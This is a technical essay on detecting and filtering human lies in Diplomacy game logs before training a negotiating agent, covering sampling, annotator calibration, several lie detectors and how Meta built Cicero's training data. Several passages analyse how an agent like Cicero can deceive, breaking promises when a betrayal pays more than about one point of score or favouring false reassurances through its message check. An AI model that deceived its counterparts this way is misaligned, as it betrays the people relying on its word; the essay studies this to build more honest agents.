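Before building a detector, a developer needs to know roughly how common lies are in the log and how much to trust the people labeling them. The developer can learn both from a modest, carefully collected random sample.

1. **Sample many games.** Lies made up 4.5% of messages in Peskov and colleagues' nine training games and 8.4% in their test games, so a few games can give a badly wrong estimate. It is better to pick several hundred games at random, then one pair of players and one turn from each, and label everything those two players wrote to each other that turn.

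2. **Have two people label each conversation separately, in two passes.** On the first pass they see the earlier messages and the board, but not the orders for that turn. They note what each player promised and whether anything seems deceptive. On the second pass they see the orders and record the outcome: whether the player kept each promise, whether they warned the recipient of a change, and what the recipient lost. Keeping the two sets of answers apart makes it harder for hindsight to turn every broken promise into a lie. "Can't tell" should be an option on both passes.

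3. **Test the annotators against senders.** The same people should also label some of Peskov and colleagues' conversations without seeing the players' own labels. This gives their recall r and false positive rate f, with the sender's label as the standard. If the budget allows, a few new games with a labeling bot would provide a test closer to the developer's own data.

4. **Estimate the base rate, with its uncertainty.** If the annotators flag a share q of the sample, the corrected estimate of the share of lies is

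b = (q − f) / (r − f).

The correction works only if r is well above f. For the experts in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, r was 4% and f was 0.85%. They flagged 1% of messages, which corresponds to a base rate of about 5%. If they had flagged 1.5%, the estimate would have been 21%. With annotators like these, a developer would do better to start from the rates in games with sender labels, which are about 4% to 8%, and allow for the possibility that casual players on webDiplomacy lied more often or less often than paid volunteers.

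Sample size matters even when the labels are perfect. If 5 of 100 messages are lies, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. With 50 lies in 1,000 messages it narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%. Messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, which widens the range again. If each conversation contributes m messages and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only as much as one that is smaller by a factor of

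1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between messages in the same conversation, 1,000 labeled messages carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. This is the reason to take a single turn from each game instead of a whole correspondence.

The developer can later use the same sample to test a detector, but a thousand messages are less adequate for that purpose. They would contain only about 50 lies, and if a detector caught 30 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, even before allowing for labeling mistakes.

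## Building an automatic detector

Players in Peskov and colleagues' study labeled about 17,000 messages, but Meta's logs contain nearly 13 million, so a program has to do most of the flagging. Its accuracy depends mainly on the evidence it can use. Some detectors read only the wording of a message. Others compare a promise with the orders that followed, or estimate how much the sender would gain by breaking it. A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether messages in a conversation are deceptive, or estimate how each message would change the agent that trains on it instead of classifying the message.

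### Wording

Peskov and colleagues trained several detectors on nine of their twelve games, tuned them on a tenth and tested them on the other two. The simplest used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. One version used word lists from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* as features, for things such as claims, comparisons and references to the future. Another, called a bag of words, gave every word its own weight and ignored word order.

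The more elaborate detectors used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The "context LSTM" condenses each message this way and then reads the condensed messages in order, so its prediction can depend on what the players said earlier. Some versions also received the power difference, which is the sender's supply centres minus the recipient's, on the idea that a stronger player may feel freer to lie. If Italy has 7 centres and writes to Germany, which has 2, the power difference is 5. Because lies were rare, training penalized errors on lies more heavily than errors on truths.

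The table gives each detector's macro F1, the average of its F1 for lies and its F1 for truths, on a scale of 100.

| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 |
| Never flagging anything | 47.8 |
| Word lists | 52.8 |
| Word lists and power | 52.9 |
| Bag of words | 54.3 |
| Bag of words and power | 54.9 |
| LSTM, one message at a time | 53.8 |
| Context LSTM | 55.8 |
| Context LSTM and power | 57.2 |
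| Context LSTM, power and BERT | 56.1 |
| Human recipients | 58.1 |

BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Adding it didn't help, probably because there were too few Diplomacy messages to adapt it.

Half of this score comes from recognizing truthful messages, which is easy when nearly all messages are truthful. A detector that never flags anything gets an F1 of 95.6 for truthful messages and 0 for lies. The best detector, the context LSTM with power, caught 38 of the 207 lies in the test games. Together with its macro F1, this implies that it flagged about 157 messages, about 119 of them truthful. Its precision was therefore about 24%, and its F1 for lies was about 21, slightly below the recipients' 22.5.

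The recipients caught 42 of the 207 lies, and the detector caught only ten of those. Pooling their flags would have caught 70 lies but would also have included both sets of false alarms. The detector did better than the recipients on vague excuses and on grand promises about the future. Half of the lies that both caught contained the word "support".

Some of the bag-of-words detector's cues are unsurprising. "Sincerely", "frankly" and words that turn up in apologies and quarrels counted toward a lie, while "dude", "fyi" and "weekend" counted toward the truth. Context helped with some messages that look innocent alone. The single-message detector missed the lie when France told Austria that it feared an alliance between Russia and Turkey. The version with context caught it because the conversation included an earlier question about whether Austria was cooperating with Turkey.

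The detector misses short, practical lies. In one that also fooled the recipient, a player says they are thinking of attacking England early and would find the other player's support very helpful, which is what an honest player would write too.

Other cues could do harm in a filter. Place names such as Budapest and Sevastopol counted as evidence of a lie because players fight over them, while Berlin, which is usually secure, counted as evidence of the truth. A filter that used these weights would remove a disproportionate number of honest apologies and honest messages about contested places, leaving the agent with fewer examples of how to negotiate where negotiation matters most.

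A later detector for the same games changes how training treats the labels. Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, left BERT unchanged and trained only 1,345 parameters on top of it, using features such as hedging, pronouns, sentiment and the difference in score. They treated the marked lies as known lies and all other messages as unlabeled, a mixture in which an assumed share π (here 5%) are lies. The standard way to estimate a detector's average error from such data is

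R = π · E_lies[ℓ(flag)] + E_unlabeled[ℓ(pass)] − π · E_lies[ℓ(pass)]

where ℓ(flag) is the penalty for failing to flag a message that should be flagged, ℓ(pass) is the penalty for failing to pass one that should pass, and E averages over the group named. The middle term treats every unlabeled message as honest, and the last term subtracts the penalty this wrongly adds for the lies among them.

The resulting macro F1 was 0.60. Kuwar and colleagues don't report precision or recall for lies, but if the detector's F1 for truths was about 0.94, like that of the older LSTM, its F1 for lies was about 0.26, a small improvement. The method seems better suited to old logs than to the data they tested it on, where senders had also marked their honest messages. The developer of a filter is likely to have a few hundred confirmed lies and millions of unlabeled messages. But the formula assumes that the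 confirmed lies are typical, and lies discovered during a game may not be.

Research on other kinds of text gives little reason to expect detectors based on wording to do much better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. If a detector with that accuracy were equally accurate on lies and truths, only about 13% of the statements it flagged in a log with 5% lies would be lies. When nine in ten statements belonged to the same class, the average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved by always choosing the larger class.

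Models lost another 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Loconte and colleagues also cite cases where a detector trained on deceptive opinions fell to chance on deceptive statements of intention. Promises in Diplomacy are statements of intention, while about 42% of the reports were about fake reviews. Developers should therefore be wary of off-the-shelf lie detectors. Even a detector trained on Peskov and colleagues' games would probably be less accurate on the casual players of webDiplomacy.

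### Promises and orders

The orders in a Diplomacy log are much better evidence of deception than tone is, if a program can work out what the players promised. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* extracts these promises with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what to whom as a graph. Two differently worded offers of the same support should produce the same graph.

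Messages are hard to turn into checkable promises. In one, England tells Germany that Germany can take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and adds "I will support you there." The program has to identify "there" as Sweden, "you" as a German fleet in the Skagerrak, and "I" as an English fleet in Norway. The text doesn't state any of this, so the annotators who prepared the training data also saw the sender, the recipient, the season and the board.

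The researchers annotated 8,878 utterances from Peskov and colleagues' games as graphs. About half contained no action, only 598 specified their actions completely, and the rest left out details such as the type of unit, its location, or what a player was agreeing to. The researchers trained a parser on these graphs and scored it with Smatch, which measures the overlap between two graphs on a scale from 0 to 100. A parser trained on ordinary English scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy data raised the score to 61.9. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6.

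The broken-commitment test had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71 on the parsed promises in a sample of about 4,800 messages. Parsing errors caused some of the false alarms. The detector also looks back only one message, so it can miss agreements that players reach over a longer exchange.

These figures measure how well the detector finds broken commitments, and even a detector with a perfect score would miss most lies. In the games with Cicero, the detector flagged 98 of the roughly 7,400 messages that people sent. If its precision and recall were the same there as in the sample, about 70 messages contained a broken commitment, or slightly under 1%. Players in those games marked 4.3% of their messages as lies, so even if every broken commitment was a deliberate lie, the detector could have caught less than a quarter of the lies.

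The detector removes very little by mistake, since only about 48 of its 98 flags would be wrong. It is already a reasonable tool for teaching a program to identify the moves a message proposes. The current parser is a small model trained on a few thousand examples, and a better one would improve the detector.

### What a betrayal would gain

Experienced players also consider whether an offer is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* turns this into a detector called CTRL-D, short for "counterfactual RL against deception". The detector parses a message into a proposal, then uses Cicero's value function to estimate how well each player will do if everyone plays a given set of moves.

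Suppose player j proposes that player i play âᵢ and promises to play âⱼ in return. Without hats, aᵢ is what i would otherwise do, and aⱼ is what j might do instead of keeping the promise. With uᵢ and uⱼ as the values to the two players, CTRL-D calculates

bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ).

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer is honest. The switch is what the recipient loses by accepting if the proposer breaks the promise. The edge is what a treacherous proposer gains if the recipient accepts.

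Suppose France asks England to move its fleet from the English Channel to the North Sea and promises to keep the French fleet in Brest. France could instead sail into the empty Channel and threaten London. The values below are invented and represent each player's expected share of the final score.

| English fleet | French fleet | Value to England | Value to France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the North Sea | Stays in Brest | 0.22 | 0.15 |
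| Stays in the Channel | Stays in Brest | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Goes to the North Sea | Enters the Channel | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Stays in the Channel | Tries to enter the Channel | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The bait is 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04, the switch is 0.22 − 0.11 = 0.11, and the edge is 0.21 − 0.13 = 0.08. England has a reason to accept, but a betrayal would hurt it badly and benefit the neighbour it is dealing with.

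However, the three numbers would be the same if France were honest, because they measure the temptation to lie, which people often resist. CTRL-D therefore feeds them into a small neural network together with BERT's representation of the message. The network learns which combinations tend to indicate lies by training on 1,844 labeled messages from Peskov and colleagues' games.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on another 1,000 messages from those games, including 80 lies. They compared it with the context LSTM and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In one version, Llama received the board, the message and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and classified the message directly. In the other, Llama compared the proposed orders with the predicted ones, and the program flagged the message if at least half differed. The counts for Llama and the LSTM are approximate,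 except for the 412.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Lies caught (of 80) | Honest messages flagged (of 920) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 19 | 1 |
| CTRL-D with parsing corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 24 | 1 |
| Context LSTM with power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 14 | 38 |
| Llama, direct verdict | 0.095 | 0.551 | 44 | 412 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | 5 | 30 |

(The paper's running text gives the LSTM's precision as 0.104, but only 0.263 is consistent with the F1 it reports.)

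CTRL-D's one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. The detector correctly identified that Germany could gain in the short term by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its word.

The precision of 0.950 rests on only 20 flagged messages, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 76% to 99%. On Meta's larger dataset, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. A lower base rate of lies can't explain much of this drop, because the original error rates would still give a precision of about 92% on data with 5% lies. The standard for counting a message as a lie also changed, from senders' own labels to the judgments of outside reviewers, who could confirm only lies about orders. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from this change and how much from unfamiliar players.

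Low recall is a more serious problem for a filter. Correcting the parser's mistakes by hand recovered only five of the 61 missed lies, because 41 of them contained no explicit proposal to evaluate. If 5% of the messages in Meta's data are lies, the flags caught about a fifth of them.

Because CTRL-D is meant for use during a game, it has to guess aⱼ. A developer filtering finished games could instead use the orders the proposer actually entered. The switch would then measure the damage those orders did to someone who trusted the proposal, and it would be zero if the proposer kept the promise. This would probably have prevented the false alarm about Germany above, but the paper doesn't test it. The method would require a good value function for the game, which exists for Diplomacy because Meta released Cicero's.

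### Language models as judges

Llama's direct verdicts were barely better than chance. It flagged nearly half of the sample, and 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. It often treated Cicero's predicted orders as the sender's real plan. In one case, it misread a predicted order to hold a unit in Munich as a French attack on Germany, and concluded that the order contradicted France's truthful message.

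The performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a short prompt is weak evidence of what language models can do, and researchers have tested stronger ones on human lies in other games. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game with a single night. Twelve models received the conversation, the rules, and images and audio of the speaker, and classified each utterance as true, false or neutral (a question, guess or opinion).

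GPT-4o identified false statements best, with an F1 of 0.30 on 819 utterances from beginners and 0.42 on 1,541 from more experienced players. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.19 and 0.33. Overall accuracy was again misleading because most utterances were neutral. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the most accurate model on the beginners' games, at 76.4%, but its F1 for false statements was zero.

Other studies test whether models can identify the deceptive players. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of 28 human games of Mafia, cut off after different in-game days, and asked it to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly 59% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing, and both 13% of the time, compared with 3%. By the third day, these figures rose to 74% and 17%. The dialogue therefore contains some evidence of who is lying. But a developer with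 the log usually knows the roles already, and needs to find out which of a mafia member's statements were false. The paper counts everything the mafia said as a lie, so it doesn't test this.

In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo identified the mafia less often when GPT-4o agents played the game than when humans did. Logs of AI play may therefore be harder to clean than logs of human play. But the transcripts also differed in message length, with the AI players averaging 110 words per message and the humans about six.

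Machine-written games are a tempting source of training data for detectors because a program can label every lie as it writes it. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 250 games of Avalon, in which a few secretly evil players try to sabotage the group's missions. They used language models to write the dialogue from a list of 37 honest and deceptive tactics, then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the two evil players. On 25 new machine-written games, their best detector correctly identified both players in 18, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

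They then tried the trained detectors on 20 games between people. Training raised the round-by-round F1 from about 0.45 to between 0.53 and 0.60. The final verdicts were less encouraging, as the detector that had solved 72% of the machine-written games solved 35% of the human ones. Across all versions, the rate ranged from 20% to 47%. Without any training, Qwen3-8B solved 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt, and random guessing would solve 10%.

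The prompt mattered at least as much as the training. With one set of output instructions, the untrained model solved one of the 20 human games when the prompt gave only basic rules, and eight when the prompt also included fuller game records and advice on weighing evidence. It is therefore worth trying several prompts before concluding that one language model is a better judge than another. Prompt wording can also lead to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to continue in 16 of the 25 machine-written games until the researchers reworded instructions that mentioned its reasoning.

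None of these studies tests one of the strongest models of late 2026 on individual human lies in a negotiation game. The closest evidence comes from *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), in which four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether 700 human statements, such as court testimony, hotel reviews and denials of cheating, were deceptive. On average, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people.

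Markowitz and Levine also gave the models documents on seven theories of deception. Accuracy stayed at 54.5%, but the share of statements the models labeled true varied with the theory. It was 88% with documents on truth-default theory and 32% with documents on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others can check. A developer who put a theory of lying into the prompt could therefore delete between 12% and 68% of messages, depending on the theory, without making the filter any more accurate.

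The models had nothing to check most of those statements against, but a play log often includes evidence that can be used for this. Kang and colleagues created their labels by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the players' roles and night actions along with the transcript. Under their rules, a statement is false if it contradicts what the speaker privately knew at the time. When people checked a fifth of the beginners' data, they agreed with 96.6% of the labels. Without the hidden information, the same model had an F1 of only 0.19 for false statements in the beginners' games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since it is easy to agree on neutral utterances, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge's information matters more than its skill at reading people.

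The sensible detector for a Werewolf log is a language model that sees the hidden roles. For Diplomacy, it would be a strong model that sees both players' final orders and the sender's messages to everyone else. Such a model would easily catch Germany promising England peace while planning with France to attack England, even before any order broke the promise. Llama had neither kind of evidence. The method would still mistake some changes of plan for lies.

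### The effect on the trained model

A developer who wants an honest agent ultimately cares about what the agent learns from a message, and some methods estimate this directly. One family, called data attribution, traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Let q be a false promise that the agent should not write, in a situation where its planned moves contradict it. A standard estimate of the influence of a training example z on q is

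I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the training loss, ∇L is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to increase that loss fastest, and H describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. A positive value means that training on z makes the model more likely to write q. The developer could average this over many false promises and remove the demonstrations with the highest scores.

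Persona vectors are a cheaper alternative. The developer has a language model write deceptive and honest replies to the same prompts, records its internal activations for each, and subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one. The result, v, is a direction associated with deception. A demonstration with context x and human message y then gets the score

s(x, y) = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

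where h is the model's average activation over a message and y′ is what the model would have written itself. A high score suggests that learning to write y instead of y′ would push the model toward deception.

In principle, both methods could flag messages that checking orders would miss, such as warm assurances of friendship before an attack, and could ignore lies that teach the agent nothing harmful. But like imitation learning, they give a sincere promise and a false one with the same wording identical scores if the context contains only the board and the conversation.

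Adding the writer's orders to the context would separate honest promises from deceptive ones. A promise to go to Sweden would then follow either an order to go to Sweden or an order to attack Norway, and only the second example would teach the agent to say one thing while doing another. The scores would still depend on the examples used to compute q or v. If the model's deceptive replies contain a lot of flattery and apologies, v will partly measure those, and the filter will remove honest messages that contain them, as a word list would.

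None of the detectors for Diplomacy, Werewolf, Mafia or Avalon described above uses either method, so those studies offer no precision or recall figures to compare with CTRL-D's. As an inexpensive first test, a developer could score all 17,289 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games and check whether the thousand highest-scoring messages contain many more than the roughly 49 lies expected by chance.

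## A full-scale case: how Meta filtered the data for its Diplomacy agent

Meta's team had nearly thirteen million unlabeled messages and used its lie detector to help infer the intents behind them, a narrower job than cleaning the data for an imitator. Cicero's dialogue model writes each message to fit an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if they stopped talking right after that message. To learn this, the model needed an intent for every human message in its training data. Players never recorded their intents, and Bakhtin and colleagues couldn't just infer them from the orders entered later, because a lie or a later change of plan would make the inferred intents wrong. The team used the filter to reduce the errors caused by lies.

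### Scoring a turn by the complaint it would provoke

Diplomacy players who discover a betrayal often say so. A language model trained on their messages picks up when such complaints tend to come, and the team used this as a lie detector that needed no labeled lies. For each turn, Bakhtin and colleagues calculated a "lie score":

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ)

Here Dₜ is the dialogue during turn t, sₜ is the state of the game in that turn, and sₜ₊₁ is the state at the start of the next turn, after everyone has seen the orders. The messages m come from a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". Pᵢ→ⱼ is the probability that player i then sends m to player j, so i is the possible victim and j the possible liar. The sum allows for different wordings of the same complaint. Because the formula takes the maximum, one badly betrayed player is enough to give the turn a high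 score.

Suppose England promises to support Germany into Belgium, then sends its fleet into Holland, which Germany had left empty. England and France also agree to stay out of the Channel, and both keep the agreement. The probabilities below and the second accusation are invented.

| Accuser → accused | "You lied to me last turn" | "That isn't what you promised" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany → England | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 |
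| England → Germany | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| France → England | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| England → France | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

If no other pair scores higher, the lie score for the turn is 0.0065. If England had kept its promise, Germany's row might have added up to 0.0004, and the score would have been 0.0005.

These scores are useful only for ranking turns. They aren't probabilities that someone lied, because any exact sentence is unlikely even after a blatant betrayal. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

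The score also doesn't depend on whether Germany complained. It measures how likely a typical player in Germany's position would be to complain, so it can flag a lie even if the victim forgave or overlooked it. Unlike the detectors that have to warn a player during the game, it uses the state at the start of the next turn, which shows what England did. The scoring model didn't take intents as input, since the filtering was a step toward producing them.

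The share of lying that a 5% cut can remove depends on what counts as a turn, and the description can be read in two ways. The maximum over pairs suggests one score for all players together, in which case filtering out a turn for England's betrayal would also remove any messages between Austria and Turkey. But the stated aim was to predict whether "a player's dialogue" matched that player's own orders, which suggests a separate score for each player.

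The difference is large. By the keyword count in *Should I Trust You?*, 1.65% of the messages in Peskov and colleagues' games were lies about moves. Suppose that people on webDiplomacy told such lies at the same rate, that the lies were spread evenly, and that a game had 16 turns with talk, or about 20 messages per turn. About 28% of turns would then contain a lie about moves, and a 5% cut could remove at most three in ten of those lies, even with a perfect ranking. If each player's turn is counted separately, though, just under 5% of turns would contain one, and the cut would be about the right size. Real lies cluster in fewer turns, which would make the cut more effective on either reading.

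### Labeling every message with an intent

The team used the remaining 95% of turns to train an "intent model", which uses the conversation, the board and the earlier orders to predict the orders a player will enter. With most of the flagrant lies removed, the model was less likely to predict that a player who offers support will attack.

The intent model then labeled the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange between England, which has a fleet in the North Sea, and France, which has an army in Belgium. England asks whether France wants support in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. The model labels England's first message "North Sea supports Belgium, Belgium holds" and its second "North Sea supports Belgium to Holland, Belgium moves to Holland". Using the final orders as labels would have attached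 the move to Holland to both messages, although nobody had mentioned Holland when England asked its question.

To get a different label for each message, the team did three things:

1. It cut off the conversation right after the message, so that later changes of plan could not affect the label.

2. It added two invented messages at the end, one from each player, reading "I've entered those orders." These signaled that both players had agreed to whatever the message proposed.

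3. It limited the conversations that the intent model received. To predict the sender's moves, the model got everything the sender had written to or heard from anyone. To predict the recipient's moves, it got only the messages between those two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

The third step may let some lies through. If England plans with France to attack Germany and then promises Germany support, the intent model's input for England's moves includes the conversation with France. The model could reasonably predict the attack and attach it to the promise. The two invented messages make the model more likely to predict the promised support instead, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often this works.

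To test the labels, team members marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each one mentioned. For example, they marked "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with the order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A prediction counted as correct if it contained the marked orders.

| Intent model | Correct | Approximate number of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | 149 |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% | 169 |
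| With the two messages of agreement | 93% | 180 |
| Trained only on the "truthful" turns | 97% | 188 |

Each row adds one step to the row above. The lie filter added the last four points, or about eight messages, which is less than either of the other steps added. One reason is probably that an intent model trained on all the data already learns that most promises are kept, so it will usually predict the promised move even when the promise is false.

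A net gain of eight messages is a small basis for judging a filter. If the filter corrected eight labels and spoiled none, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it corrected twelve and spoiled four, the figure would be about 8%. The published totals fit both cases. The gain is about what one would expect if the filter fixed the lies and little else, since a lie rate of 4% to 5% would mean eight to ten lies among the 194 messages, but nobody has published which messages changed.

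A prediction can also contain other actions and still pass the test. If a message offers support in Belgium, a label with that support counts as correct even if it also includes an attack on the recipient elsewhere.

### What became of the lies

Writers often say that Cicero's dialogue model imitated only truthful players. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) write that Meta's team "trained the dialogue model on a truthful subset of game data" and excluded deceptive data. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* says that the team trained Cicero on a truthful subset but doesn't specify which of Cicero's models.

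Only the intent model was trained on the filtered turns. Bakhtin and colleagues set aside 20,563 messages for validation and used "the rest for training" the dialogue model. Those remaining 12,881,099 messages included lies. The intent model labeled all of them, including messages from turns that had been excluded from its own training data as too suspicious.

| Model | Purpose | Training data |
|---|---|---|
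| Dialogue model without intents | Scores turns for likely lies | Human messages |
| Intent model | Labels messages with moves | Games with the most suspicious 5% of turns removed |
| Dialogue model | Writes Cicero's messages | All training messages, with their intent labels |
| Imitation intent model | Predicts which moves a person would talk about next | The intent labels |
| Action model | Predicts what other players will do, given the talk | Human games, with no truthfulness filter mentioned |

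(The models that the team trained by reinforcement learning don't appear in the table, because they used no dialogue.)

The action model needs the lies, since it has to predict players who break their word.

This arrangement fits Andrew Goff's remark to VICE that the language model had to overcome the density of lying in its training data. The common account fits it less well, because removing the lies would have left little to overcome. A model produced the intent labels, and people labeled only small samples for testing and tuning, so VICE's description of a corpus "diligently labeled by human hands" is also misleading.

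The lies therefore stayed in the data with different information attached, which amounts to relabeling them. For example, suppose Germany asks England for support into Belgium in 100 games. England promises support and gives it in 90 of them, promises support but attacks in eight, and refuses and attacks in the other two. The table shows which messages the dialogue model would learn to associate with each intent, assuming the filter and the labels are perfect.

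| Treatment | Messages with the intent "support" | Messages with the intent "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Label with the actual orders | 90 promises | 8 promises, 2 refusals |
| Delete the lies | 90 promises | 2 refusals |
| Relabel the lies | 98 promises | 2 refusals |

A model trained on the first row has learned to lie. When told that England is going to attack, it promises support 80% of the time, just as the people did. Deleting or relabeling the lies prevents this. Relabeling also keeps eight more examples of how to word an offer of support, which are still useful because a competent lie reads like a sincere promise.

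Both remedies leave only two examples of what to say before an attack, both honest refusals, so a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm. If the intent model labels just one of the eight false promises with the attack, the dialogue model will learn from one promise and two refusals, and it will promise support in about a third of the cases where England is about to attack. The filter's four points may therefore matter more than they appear to, because they probably include some of the labels that determine what the agent tells players it is about to attack.

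Bakhtin and colleagues found that the shortage of honest refusals caused problems during play. They write that hostile intents sometimes took the dialogue model outside the range of its training data because people in adversarial situations "may rarely communicate their intent honestly". The model then has little to condition on except the style of the conversation so far, which may well be friendly.

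### Giving the dialogue model the real plan

In training, the intent model infers the intent from a human message. During play, the message hasn't been written yet, so Cicero's planner supplies the intent. Cicero's part of that intent is the moves it currently plans to make. The planner picks a single set of moves to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its actions. Because the dialogue model has learned to write messages that match their intents, it tends to describe the real plan.

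The agent's honesty comes from combining the filter, the relabeling and the link to the plan. The same dialogue model would write fluent lies if the planner passed it the intent "support" while preparing an attack. Nothing in its training discourages this, because it never receives the true plan separately and so can't detect a false intent. A developer who copied only the 5% filter and trained an ordinary imitator on the remaining data would get neither the relabeling nor the link to the plan.

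The link between Cicero's plan and its messages has several gaps. One is that it covers only the current turn. An intent also includes moves for later turns, through the next one in which units move, but to save time Cicero takes these from the model that predicts what people would talk about. A promise about next season therefore reflects what a human player might say rather than Cicero's own planning.

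Another is that the recipient's half of the intent is a suggestion. The planner picks the move that is best for Cicero from those that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly discuss. This isn't necessarily deceptive, since the move may also benefit the recipient, but the planner doesn't choose it for that reason.

The plan can also change after Cicero has described it, as MetaAI_Official acknowledged, because the planner recomputes the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the last one. There is a small charge for going back on a conversation, because the planner picks the action a that maximizes

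u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u is Cicero's expected share of the final score and τ(a) is the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would play a. Suppose that τ is 60% for the promised move and 2% for a betrayal. The promised move then has an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.60 / 0.02), or about 0.01. Cicero will break its word if doing so raises its expected score by more than about one percentage point, when the average player's score is 14%. That is enough to settle a near tie in favour of the promise, but not enough to prevent a profitable betrayal.

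Finally, the dialogue model sometimes writes a message that doesn't fit its intent. In five games with an early version of the agent, annotators found 20 such messages among 1,013. The team added a check that calculates how probable the planned move looks before and after each outgoing message, and rejects the message if the probability drops by more than a small amount. It caught 65% of the mismatches, or 13 of the 20, and also rejected 24% of the other messages. That is about 18 acceptable messages rejected for every mismatch caught, which would be a very poor rate for a data filter but is tolerable here because the dialogue model can write another message.

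A second check on outgoing messages has a different aim. Bakhtin and colleagues added it to stop Cicero from revealing its planned attacks to their targets. In sensitive situations, Cicero estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and how well its planned moves would then do. It discards the three worst candidates and picks one of the other five at random. The team set the threshold for a sensitive situation so that the check would apply about 15% of the time.

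Starace and colleagues attribute Cicero's deception to this check, which they say rejects messages that would disclose a hostile plan. It does tend to reject such messages, but it ranks messages by their expected value, not by what they disclose. If Cicero is about to attack, an honest warning will usually rank near the bottom. A false reassurance that passed the other check could rank near the top, because it would persuade the victim to leave a border open. So although the data labels favour honesty, this filter favours withholding plans and could occasionally favour a lie.

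### What nobody measured

The only evidence for the lie filter itself is the four-point gain in label accuracy. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report the precision or recall of the lie score, so readers can't tell what share of the removed turns contained lies, or what share of the lies the filter removed. They also give only an example of the accusations they used, which makes the score hard to reproduce exactly, and they did not release the message data.

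The team also didn't compare finished agents trained with and without the filter. The closest test was a set of games between bots in which they removed other parts of Cicero. Against six agents that imitated human play, versions without intents or without message filters did as well as the full agent or better. This is weak evidence about the value of intents, because the imitators became more cooperative toward anyone who wrote to them often, whatever the messages contained. They learned this from the human data, where many friendly messages tend to go with friendly behaviour.

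The missing comparison matters because Cicero differs from a plain imitator in many ways. MetaAI_Official called control through intents "critical to this research", and the ratings of sample messages support that. But they don't show that an agent whose intent model had trained on all the turns would have been noticeably less honest. On the published evidence, 93% of the labels would still be correct without the lie filter if the other two steps were kept. One would need to know whether the remaining errors would fall mostly on promises made before attacks, and a test set of 194 messages is too small to show that.

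### Lies that lead to no complaint

A detector built on players' complaints can miss lies that the players don't notice. The scoring model uses the board and the possible victim's own conversations. If Russia falsely tells Turkey that Austria is planning an attack, Turkey may never find out, and nothing on the board or in Turkey's messages will lead the scoring model to predict an accusation.

Such lies are probably common. About two thirds of the lies in Peskov and colleagues' games didn't mention a move, so many would have left no broken order for the victim to notice. The formula also needs a next turn, so as written it can't score the last turn of a game, when betraying an ally is tempting because the ally can't retaliate.

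One victim's silence makes little difference, because the score depends on what players usually do. But if a whole class of victims tends to keep quiet, the model learns to predict silence from them. Players who are nearly eliminated may stop writing, and experienced players may hide their annoyance because they need the liar's help next turn. The filter would then miss lies told to these players and catch those told to players who are quick to protest.

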